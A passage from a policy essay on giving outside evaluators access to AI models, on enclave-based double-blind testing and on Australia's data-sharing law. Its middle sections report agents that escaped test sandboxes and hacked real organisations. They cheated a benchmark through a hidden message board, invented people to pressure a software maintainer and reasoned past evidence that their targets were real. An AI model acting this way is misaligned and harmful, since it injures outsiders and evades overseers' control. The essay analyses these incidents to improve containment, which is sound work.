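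OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week exercise that summer by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed in October, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives its terms. In November, OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the limits on Apollo's access. The table compares the three arrangements.

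| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One researcher from each, for three weeks | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Material relevant to agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
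| Off limits | Not reported | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, feasibility or intellectual property; staff whom OpenAI has not selected |
| Publication | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect |

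The summer exercise is some evidence against a cynical view of developers. The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. But the public received only a summary of the 61 pages given to OpenAI, and METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

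METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous of the three. They are also exceptional within Anthropic, which is setting up three tiers of access, of which only the upper two let an evaluator publish without approval. According to Reuters, METR is in the highest tier and SecureBio is in the lowest, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio, the outside group whose work most resembles the biology evaluation described earlier, therefore has the least freedom to report on its work, although Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after the review.

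OpenAI also selects which of its own employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule guards against misunderstandings, but an employee who wanted to report a problem would have to use a channel that OpenAI controls. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

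It is doubtful whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says that this is not employee-level access. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats its right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them.

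Better access would not settle whether an evaluator is independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic published its terms a month after SE Gyges wrote, and its promise not to veto findings answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic still chose METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while conceding that the parallel is imperfect. The difference is important because banks do not invite their examiners.

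Funding also complicates evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The announcement acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them. If most of the money keeps coming from developers, evaluators will find it hard to stay financially independent of them.

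### Why developers want to keep control

Developers have legitimate reasons for controlling access. Besides the theft and misuse of weights discussed earlier, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) mentions national security. Developers also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to rivals, and embedded evaluators learn far more. Anthropic gives this as its reason for normally withholding the model's architecture (the design of its layers and connections), though it says it will try to share the architecture when a finding depends on it. Anthropic also separates the embedded team from METR staff who work with it on other projects.

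Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret too, because questions that leak into a model's training data spoil the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Xu and others that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Contracts and promises not to keep records reduce the risk, but the evaluator still has to trust the developer to honour them and to avoid accidental leaks.

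Usually, either the evaluator has to risk sending its questions to the developer, or the developer has to risk handing over its weights. A 2024 experiment tried to avoid both risks.

### The trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined

The trial was meant to test Anthropic's model on biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, without AISI seeing the model's weights or Anthropic seeing the questions. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software, PySyft. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, is a first-hand account of the trial.

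The evaluation used public material in place of real secrets. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model. Five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers, stood in for AISI's confidential tests. The participants treated both as confidential to test the procedure.

The two assets met in a secure enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI, in a Microsoft data centre. In their 2026 paper, Trask and colleagues explain how such an enclave earns the trust of people who do not control it:

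1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary encryption key and uses it to scramble everything the enclave holds in memory. The data centre's staff could examine the memory and learn nothing from it.
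3. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprints and sends them to both parties in an *attestation* report.
4. Each party compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. Only if they match does it send its secret, over an encrypted connection.

The attestation shows which program is running, but the parties still have to make sure that the program is safe, because an attested program could send the weights to an outsider. People at both organisations in the trial therefore had to agree on the code.

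A researcher wrote the evaluation using mock assets, which were invented stand-ins in the same format as the real model and questions. The researcher then submitted the code with rules on what inputs were allowed, how it would run and who would get the result. Staff at Anthropic and AISI reviewed and signed it. The enclave then loaded GPT-2 and the five rows of questions, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down.

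*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) points out that Anthropic could see the evaluation code, though not the questions. This was harmless in the trial because the code only fed questions into the model, but the code for a more elaborate test could reveal the questions. For example, if a line of code marked an answer correct only when it named a certain temperature, a biologist at Anthropic could guess the question. AISI would have to keep such details in the hidden data. The mock questions also revealed the format of the real ones. The researcher, meanwhile, could see the model's whole architecture. GPT-2's architecture was already public, but a frontier developer would want to hide its own.

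With everyone on a call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Beers and Toner say only that the run took "under two hours", so OpenMined's figures are the better guide. But it is hard to infer from them how long a real evaluation would take, because five questions to a tiny model need almost no computing and public assets raise few legal issues. Trask and colleagues list the time needed to get each organisation's internal approval as one of their measures but give no figure for it.

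The trial therefore showed only that staff at a government institute and a company could agree on a computation, check the enclave and run the test without exchanging the assets directly. It did not show that either organisation would trust the system with something valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the central milestone, protecting both parties' real secrets, was still ahead.

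### From GPT-2 to a commercial model

Google DeepMind tried to reach that milestone in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are confidential. One set of questions, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. These questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

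The 2024 method required both sides to read all the code, but a commercial developer's code for running its model is a trade secret. PySyft's developers have a partial solution that lets a party black out sections of its code if software confirms that those sections use only operations from an approved list. The approved operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, cannot send data out of the enclave, so the other party knows that the hidden code cannot leak anything.

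Google could not fully apply this solution. Some of Gemini's code uses Google's proprietary operations, and replacing them with open ones would have been too much work for the project. AVERI knew it could not inspect all the code and accepted this. Outsiders also could not check the fingerprint of the enclave's operating system by building an identical copy, because each build uses Google's private signing keys.

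The choice of data centre also weakened the guarantee. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against them. In 2024 the cloud company was Microsoft, which had no stake in the test. In 2026 it was Google, which also owned the model and whose services signed and verified the attestation report. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says without qualification that Google cannot see the test questions. The more careful technical paper says that users must trust Google more because of its role. AVERI's protection was better than an ordinary promise of confidentiality, but it still depended partly on the company whose model AVERI was testing. Using a rival's data centre and an independent verifier would clearly improve it.

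Calling the model "frontier-class" is also generous, since it ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need about two terabytes, so the weights alone would fill 25 such chips. The largest models therefore need clusters of enclaves, which create a new risk because an observer who cannot read the encrypted messages between chips may still learn something about the model from their timing.

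OpenMined's own account lists the timing problem as one that still needs research, so Beers and Toner seem too optimistic when they say that the basic research problems are solved and only engineering remains. Enclaves are also still too inefficient for frontier models, as Charnock and colleagues noted and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) confirms. The encryption itself reduces speed by less than 5% on one chip, so it is not the main burden. In both projects, the slowest part was getting people to agree on contracts and review code.

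### What remains to be negotiated

In Five Safes terms, an enclave mostly strengthens the setting. It replaces promises about who will look at the weights and questions with hardware that stops most people from looking. It adds the most protection for the evaluator's test questions, which an ordinary interface exposes to the developer. If the evaluator assesses its questions separately under the Five Safes, as suggested earlier, it can now list the enclave as a strong control under "settings", where it previously had to rely on the developer's word.

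For outputs, the benefit depends on what the agreed code releases. If only a total score leaves the enclave, a dishonest evaluator cannot include a real request for weapon instructions and read the reply, but an honest one cannot read a strange answer to check whether it was marked correctly. AVERI received the full answers, which makes for a better test, but safety then depends again on trusting the people who run it, because the developer sees neither the questions nor the replies. The enclave also does not control what the evaluator may publish afterwards.

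The developer still controls the data dimension, meaning the version of the model under test. It decides whether to load a version with or without safeguards, and the 2024 trial did not check that the loaded model was the one customers would get. Beers and Toner list protection against swapping models in this way as a possible future feature. Researchers are also working on ways to recognise a model from its answers, though *Frontier AI Auditing* says they do not yet understand the limits of these methods well.

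The enclave barely changes the projects and people parts of the framework. Both sides must approve the code before it runs, so the developer can still refuse the whole evaluation, although it can no longer reject individual questions it dislikes. Whichever party launches the enclave can also switch it off. Much of the embedded evaluators' work could not be done in an enclave, because METR's staff at Anthropic read internal documents and talk to employees, and a conversation can't be written as code for both sides to approve in advance.

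Beers and Toner argue that the technology at least prevents developers from treating confidentiality as a conclusive reason to refuse a test. The argument is premature for a frontier model, but it will become more persuasive as enclaves improve. Developers will then need some other reason to refuse a test that would reveal none of their secrets.

A law could go further and separate the custodian's roles. Beers and Toner cite a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give researchers access to internal information if the National Science Foundation had vetted their projects. Harrington and Vermeulen likewise recommend an independently run access programme for AI models. Under such a scheme, the developer would still run the servers and protect the weights, but a public body would decide which projects were worthwhile and who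 was fit to carry them out. That body would need the expertise to judge proposals and the independence to approve ones the developer would have refused.

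## When the model acts on its own: the evaluation incidents of 2026

Ritchie designed the Five Safes for material that does nothing by itself, such as a file of survey returns. A researcher might copy or lose the file, but it will not connect to another computer on its own. A model under test can, because evaluators often run it as an agent, connected to software that lets it run programs and take many steps without a person approving each one. In 2026, agents running on models from four developers broke into other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The evaluations had a proper purpose, and the people in charge of them had permission.

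### One contractor and four developers

Most of the known break-ins happened in an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic was testing how well its models could hack so it could design suitable safeguards. Each model received a capture-the-flag exercise, a fictional scenario in which it had to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Both companies believed the environment had no internet connection, and the model's instructions stated this, but the connection was open.

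The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its commercial products, though they kept their safety training. In six runs they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

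The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 concluded in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of them, stopped. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into so few cases.

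The earliest incidents date from April, and nobody noticed them until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, and Irregular did not know about the open connection. Two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate breach, Anthropic started searching the records of 141,006 runs and found the incidents. It told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, according to OpenAI, Irregular reported that an OpenAI model running in the same environment had broken into a real website, again because the site shared a name with a fictional target.

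The next case involved Meta. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the company says that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a model internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness in a third-party service. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

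*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's account that all four developers' breaches were one issue and that it told them in late July. Constantin regards a misconfigured test environment as a supplier-management problem rather than evidence of what four different models can do. That is fair, but it should worry custodians that the same contractor's mistake defeated the precautions of four developers who had each arranged their own evaluations.

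It remains unclear why the models had internet access. CyberScoop quotes Irregular as saying that it was available "unintentionally". But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said that the connection was there to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A technical check would fix an accidental connection, but a disagreement over procedures needs a clearer agreement. Irregular's own review doesn't resolve the question. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward complains that the review gives no dates, no names of people responsible for the fixes, and nothing that an outsider could check.

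Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Under its new rules, evaluators work without internet access by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, and monitor runs as they happen. They must also phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

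### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The breach that prompted Anthropic's search took place in OpenAI's own test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking abilities and decide what safeguards the models would need. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and had tested that isolation. But the agents found previously unknown flaws in a supporting service, reached the internet and set up a shared message board.

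They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company and eventually gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, puts the number of agents on the board at about 1,200. The agents had a general method of cheating within four hours, then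 spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. OpenAI says this effort was wasted because its version of the software did not make the check the agents were trying to pass.

The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report. But OpenAI set the period under review as 7 to 13 July, which leaves out most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's network.

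OpenAI had several chances to find out sooner. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, and in early July the agents' activity brought down the supporting service. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations because the people leading the response did not know about the board. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July and connected the two a day later. It already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but was not using it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

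OpenAI now requires that monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company has also strengthened the isolation of its test environments and set clearer rules on who can stop a run.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AISI, by then the AI Security Institute, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into two simulated networks, so that staff could compare an old network with a new one. AISI ran the environment and isolated the agents from its own systems, but deliberately gave them internet access, partly so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also had the developers' hacking filters switched off.

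In ten runs, agents took 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations or otherwise went outside the test. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped everything within an hour.

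OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but set no rules for using the internet. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing filters. AISI concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Staff must now justify internet access each time. AISI is also building finer network controls, and monitoring that can block an action during a run.

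Further reviews followed on 23 October. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic restarted the run from a point shortly before the attack. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test.

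Incidents have continued since then, and not only in hacking tests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October, during an outside company's evaluation of whether models behave as intended. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but did not reach private data. Incidents have also affected data custodians. Associated Press reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June, though the portal held only aggregate figures.

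### Why vetting the people was not enough

A custodian would have rated most of these evaluations highly on projects and people. The tests measured a serious danger, and the staff worked for the developers, a specialist contractor or a government institute. No evaluator set out to harm anyone. The weakness was in the setting. A secure data centre limits what a researcher can do with the data, but the setting for an agent evaluation must also limit what the model can do to people outside the evaluation.

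AISI's setting protected the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine to reach them, but outsiders on the internet had no such barrier. Anthropic likewise ran its evaluations on machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. A data custodian would approach security the same way, because the data it has to protect is on its own systems.

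OpenAI and Irregular's clients had thought about containing the models, and all expected a sealed environment. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* rightly separates escaping from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) from acting outside the agreed scope. OpenAI's agents did both. AISI's agents did not need to escape, and Irregular's environment was not actually sealed.

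The number of runs also makes a model unlike a careless researcher. Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. If each run independently had that chance, q, of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad run in n would be:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

That comes to about 4% for 1,000 runs and 99% for 100,000. Real runs are not independent, because one misconfigured environment exposes all of them, and the rate averages over very different tests. Still, an evaluator who repeats a test thousands of times cannot rely on the model usually staying within bounds.

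The version of the model also matters. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A developer that supplies a version without these protections therefore has to strengthen the setting against both the model and the team.

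### Actions as outputs

People may use "outputs" to mean answers, findings or trade secrets, but an agent also produces actions. An economist's table stays in the secure environment until a checker releases it, whereas an agent's break-in does harm immediately, months before anyone reviews the evaluators' report.

Bailie and Gong's two flows become, in a model evaluation, one from the model to the evaluators and another from the evaluators to the public. Actions take a route that misses the evaluators altogether:

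model → other people's systems

The people on the receiving end of an unplanned flow never agreed to take part, and they may not find out that they were involved. A custodian who assessed only the two planned flows would not think to ask about these people.

Actions can still be reviewed before they take effect, but with thousands of runs a program has to do the reviewing. Anthropic now uses one internally that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Irregular has objected that existing monitors already flag offensive behaviour, which could produce many false alarms in a test that consists of hacking. A monitor given the agreed scope can check the target instead, which is a better guide than the behaviour because an attack that is expected on the simulated network is a breach at any other address. This is harder when the test legitimately needs the internet,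 as AISI's did.

Monitoring also seems to conflict with keeping the evaluator's test questions secret from the developer. Anthropic's rules avoid this conflict by having the evaluators monitor their own runs. The developer then depends on the evaluator to monitor properly, and a developer that used Irregular may want more assurance.

### Asking every question twice

One way to repair the framework is to ask all five questions about the researcher and then again about the model. They might look like this:

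| | The researcher | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is the test worth doing? | Can the model solve the task by the intended route, and do its instructions set limits? |
| People | Can the custodian trust the team? | How has this model behaved when a task proved difficult? |
| Settings | Could the team copy or misuse the model? | What can the model reach, and who can stop it? |
| Data | Which version does the team receive? | Which files, tools and passwords does the model receive? |
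| Outputs | What may the team publish? | What may the model do outside the test? |

The extra "projects" question would have been useful. A mistake in AISI's instructions made some tasks look solvable only by going out of bounds, and many of OpenAI's agents were stuck on tasks that no model had solved. Anthropic now has evaluators confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents that have no legitimate way to reach the answer tend to look for other ways.

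For the "people" question, a custodian can take assurance from a researcher's training, her signed undertaking and her worry about losing access. These measures give much less assurance about a model, and evaluators are often testing the model because nobody yet knows how it behaves. The replays show that models differ greatly, but Anthropic ran them after the incident.

A favourable answer to the "people" question could also do harm, because the Five Safes lets a custodian relax the setting for users it trusts. A committee that heard about the model that stopped by itself might decide that a loose environment was good enough. But one of OpenAI's agents hesitated over an unauthorised step, then took it when another agent posted "GO". AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits. If so, trust in the model should never be a reason to weaken the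 setting, and the "people" question loses much of its purpose.

### A separate dimension for containment

The other repair is to add a sixth dimension, with a question such as "If the model did the worst it could, whom could it harm, and how soon would somebody stop it?" The form would then have a separate section for containment, and a specific person would be responsible for it. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) already lists containment as a separate requirement, calling for federal "testing standards, containment requirements, and disclosure obligations" for evaluations of frontier models.

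A sixth question would probably have helped AISI most. To answer truthfully, AISI would have had to say that an agent could reach anyone on the internet and that no monitor was watching the runs, and somebody would have had to defend that. The question would have done little for Irregular's clients, who would have written "no internet access" and wrongly believed it. Only a rule that someone must test the isolation and record the result would have caught the mistake. OpenAI had tested its isolation and would still have missed the unknown flaws, but the second half of the question might have revealed that its monitoring was switched off.

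### Reading "settings" more widely

The framework may not need a new dimension. Custodians already ask under "settings" how well the environment prevents misuse, and a computer with no outside connection stops a program from sending data out as well as it stops a person. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) describes an example from October. The AI company Cohere says that a model under test tried to send a file to an outside server and failed because the sandbox had no route out. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training, but the sandbox would have blocked the upload in either case. Cohere competes with the model's developer, so its account deserves some caution, but the control it describes is ordinary in secure data centres.

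Green and Ritchie already have the custodian judge the setting given the people who use it. For an agent evaluation, their formula needs one more term:

setting | people, model

A sixth dimension would also be hard to discuss separately from "settings", since the same network controls restrict both the team and the model. It is therefore better to interpret the existing five dimensions more broadly, provided that the custodian records two levels of control under "settings", one for the team and one for the model. If it recorded only one, strong protection for its own systems could hide a lack of protection for outsiders. The custodian would record permitted actions under "outputs" and the check that a task is solvable under "projects".

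A sealed environment is the safest, but it may understate what a model could do with internet access, which real attackers have. Anthropic will consider internet access for outside tests of its unreleased models case by case. It will look at whether the evaluators can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope, which they may not be able to show for a model that is good at hiding what it does.

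## Australia's data-sharing law and the case against the framework

In November 2020, when the Australian government was about to write the Five Safes into national law, critics of the framework argued that strength in one dimension often cannot make up for weakness in another. In the evaluation incidents of 2026, for example, a proper purpose and trusted staff did not make up for a weak setting.

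### From policy to statute

Until 2014, Australia's federal government kept its data closed by default. Green and Ritchie describe how the Australian Bureau of Statistics, after a critical report by the public auditors, made its data open to researchers by default and adopted the Five Safes to manage access. In 2017 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended the same approach for all federal data. It estimated that better use of public data could be worth between A$7 billion and A$64 billion a year (quoted in the Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022*, 2025).

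The government published a draft bill in September 2020. By then the five dimensions were called the "data sharing principles", but their content had not changed. iTnews' *Government data sharing law falls flat* reports that the Labor party, then in opposition, pushed for changes that narrowed the bill and strengthened its safeguards. Private companies and foreign organisations lost their eligibility, and the law would lapse after five years unless Parliament acted to keep it. The Data Availability and Transparency Act came into force in April 2022.

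Under the Act, the custodian is a federal body, and only accredited government bodies and universities may ask it for data. They can use the data for public services, policy or research. Before sharing data, the parties must register an agreement that explains how they will apply each of the five principles and why the project is in the public interest. The Act then overrides secrecy laws that would otherwise forbid the transfer. The custodian may refuse any request for any reason.

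A satisfactory account of the Five Safes therefore helps to lift a legal prohibition, so the critics had good reason to ask how much such an account proves.

### No fixed standard of safety

In *Not fit for Purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) first criticise the word "safe". A custodian could make people perfectly safe by admitting nobody, and data perfectly safe by deleting it, but every useful arrangement is less than perfectly safe. Nobody has defined a scale for how safe it is, and Culnane and colleagues doubt that different organisations could apply one consistently. They prefer the practice in cryptography, where engineers rate an encryption key as good until a certain date against an attacker of a certain strength, so that the rating includes the conditions under which the key will fail.

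Green and Ritchie call this a straw man, because the framework's designers never meant "safe" as an absolute. They are right about the designers' intention. But the critics also complain that the framework has no numerical scale for safety, and the two sides largely agree that it doesn't. Green and Ritchie see the lack of numbers as a strength. They note that software can calculate the risk of re-identification to many decimal places, but the result still depends on guesses about the attacker. They also worry about how people react to numbers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the public argued over whether the infection rate was above or below one and mostly ignored the uncertainty in the estimate.

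Bailie and Gong concede that the framework gives no way to measure its five dimensions, and that a custodian who relies on it alone for an answer may be disappointed. These replies show that a false number can mislead, but they leave custodians without a shared standard, so the weaker form of this objection still holds.

As a compromise, a custodian could follow the cryptographers' habit and describe the conditions under which its controls would fail, without inventing a score. An AI developer could write, for example, that two specialists spent 40 hours trying to get past the filters on the version of 3 March and failed. An outsider would learn far more from this than from "settings: high", including that the evidence covers only one version and that the developer has to repeat the test when the next version is better at hacking or biology.

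### Procedures instead of technical protection

The framework also gives custodians no reason to prefer strong technical measures. Culnane and colleagues point out that the Five Safes does not rank differential privacy, which offers a mathematical guarantee, above k-anonymity, which attacks have defeated. An organisation can follow the framework and declare its data safe when the data has no real protection against re-identification.

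Two of the critics, Culnane and Rubinstein (2020), developed this point in their submission on the draft bill, *Consultation Response “Data Availability and Transparency Bill”*. They describe the principles as a protection based on process, which puts no technical barrier in front of a dishonest user. Such a user could train an AI model on government records to target advertisements, then delete the records and keep the model. The custodian might never see any sign of a breach. They accept that this protection may be tolerable for users who depend on future access to data, but they consider it weak to plan only for such users.

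Bailie and Gong answer that formal guarantees cover only part of the problem. Differential privacy addresses certain aspects of data and outputs, but not whether a study is ethical or lawful. This is a good answer to one of the critics' stronger claims, that robust methods such as differential privacy make the Five Safes unnecessary when a custodian releases aggregate statistics. Citing earlier work by Bailie, Green and Ritchie also argue that someone still has to choose how much noise to add, and that the most efficient choice depends on the other four dimensions.

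The critics have the stronger argument, because neither reply justifies the framework's neutrality between a proven guarantee and a promise. The framework could tell custodians to choose the technical control where both would do the same job.

Their example applies easily to AI access, since a dishonest evaluator could train an imitation on a model's answers and then delete the transcripts. A supervised room with computers that cannot save anything would be a technical barrier to this. But technical controls for AI need regular testing, because a sandbox that contained one model may not contain its successor.

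### Assessment at a single moment

Culnane and colleagues also object that a Five Safes assessment considers risk only at the time it is made. A user's motives can change after the custodian has vetted her. Research projects feed into later projects with other aims. Someone may publish a new dataset that reveals who is in the old one when the two are linked. The critics compare the custodian to a cyclist who checks her helmet, lights and brakes but then encounters a drunk driver. She should also have considered the route and the traffic, and should reassess the risks on each ride.

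Green and Ritchie do not reply to this objection directly, but they discuss a proposal for a "safe lifecycle" that covers similar ground. They think the existing framework can accommodate it, and they already present collection, processing and analysis as separate problems when they train data users. A custodian can ask the five questions again at any time, but none of the questions prompts it to do so, and a committee with a queue of new applications is unlikely to reopen an old one unless told to. The objection still holds, though a review date would largely meet it.

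The problem is worse for AI because a developer can change the model itself, sometimes within a single evaluation, whereas a survey file stays the same while the world around it changes. The UK's AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it relied on a judgement about earlier models. An approval should therefore name a version of the model and expire when the developer changes the weights, the safeguards or the tools the model can use. The custodian need not repeat the whole assessment, because its view of the evaluators' training will usually still hold, but it may need to revise its view of the setting.

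### Box-ticking and bad implementation

Culnane and colleagues say that the framework encourages a tick-the-box approach to risk. Green and Ritchie admit that this happens but blame the implementation. They cite a British government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a label they call meaningless. They also invent a terrible plan that uses all five headings, in which the custodian skips the ethics review because it will give the data only to people it trusts.

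Bailie and Gong make the same defence more carefully. They separate the theory of the Five Safes, that disclosure risk has five dimensions, from the guidelines that custodians use to manage each dimension. They say that most criticism is aimed at the guidelines and that the theory is more useful.

The distinction is sound, but it protects the framework less than these defenders suggest. A parliament cannot enact a theory of risk without also telling custodians what to do, and a researcher who applies for data deals with the guidelines. The defence also makes the framework very hard to fault, because supporters can blame any bad result on whoever implemented it. A fairer test would compare organisations that use the framework with similar ones that use something else, but neither the critics nor these defenders offer such a comparison.

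A developer could just as easily complete the form without reassessing the risks, for example by reusing last year's answers for this year's model and changing only the name. One protection would be to require new evidence under each heading the new model could have affected.

The critics also feared that the framework would displace privacy law, which already allows sharing with consent or for certain public purposes. The final Act partly addresses this concern by leaving the federal Privacy Act in force. Outside evaluators of AI models have far less law to rely on, so a developer's own access rules matter more, and weak ones would do more damage.

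### Graphic equaliser or house of cards

The critics' most important objection is that the controls depend on one another. Defenders compare the framework to a graphic equaliser, on which a custodian can turn up one slider to make up for a lower setting on another. Culnane and colleagues think a house of cards is a better comparison, because one failure can bring down several other controls.

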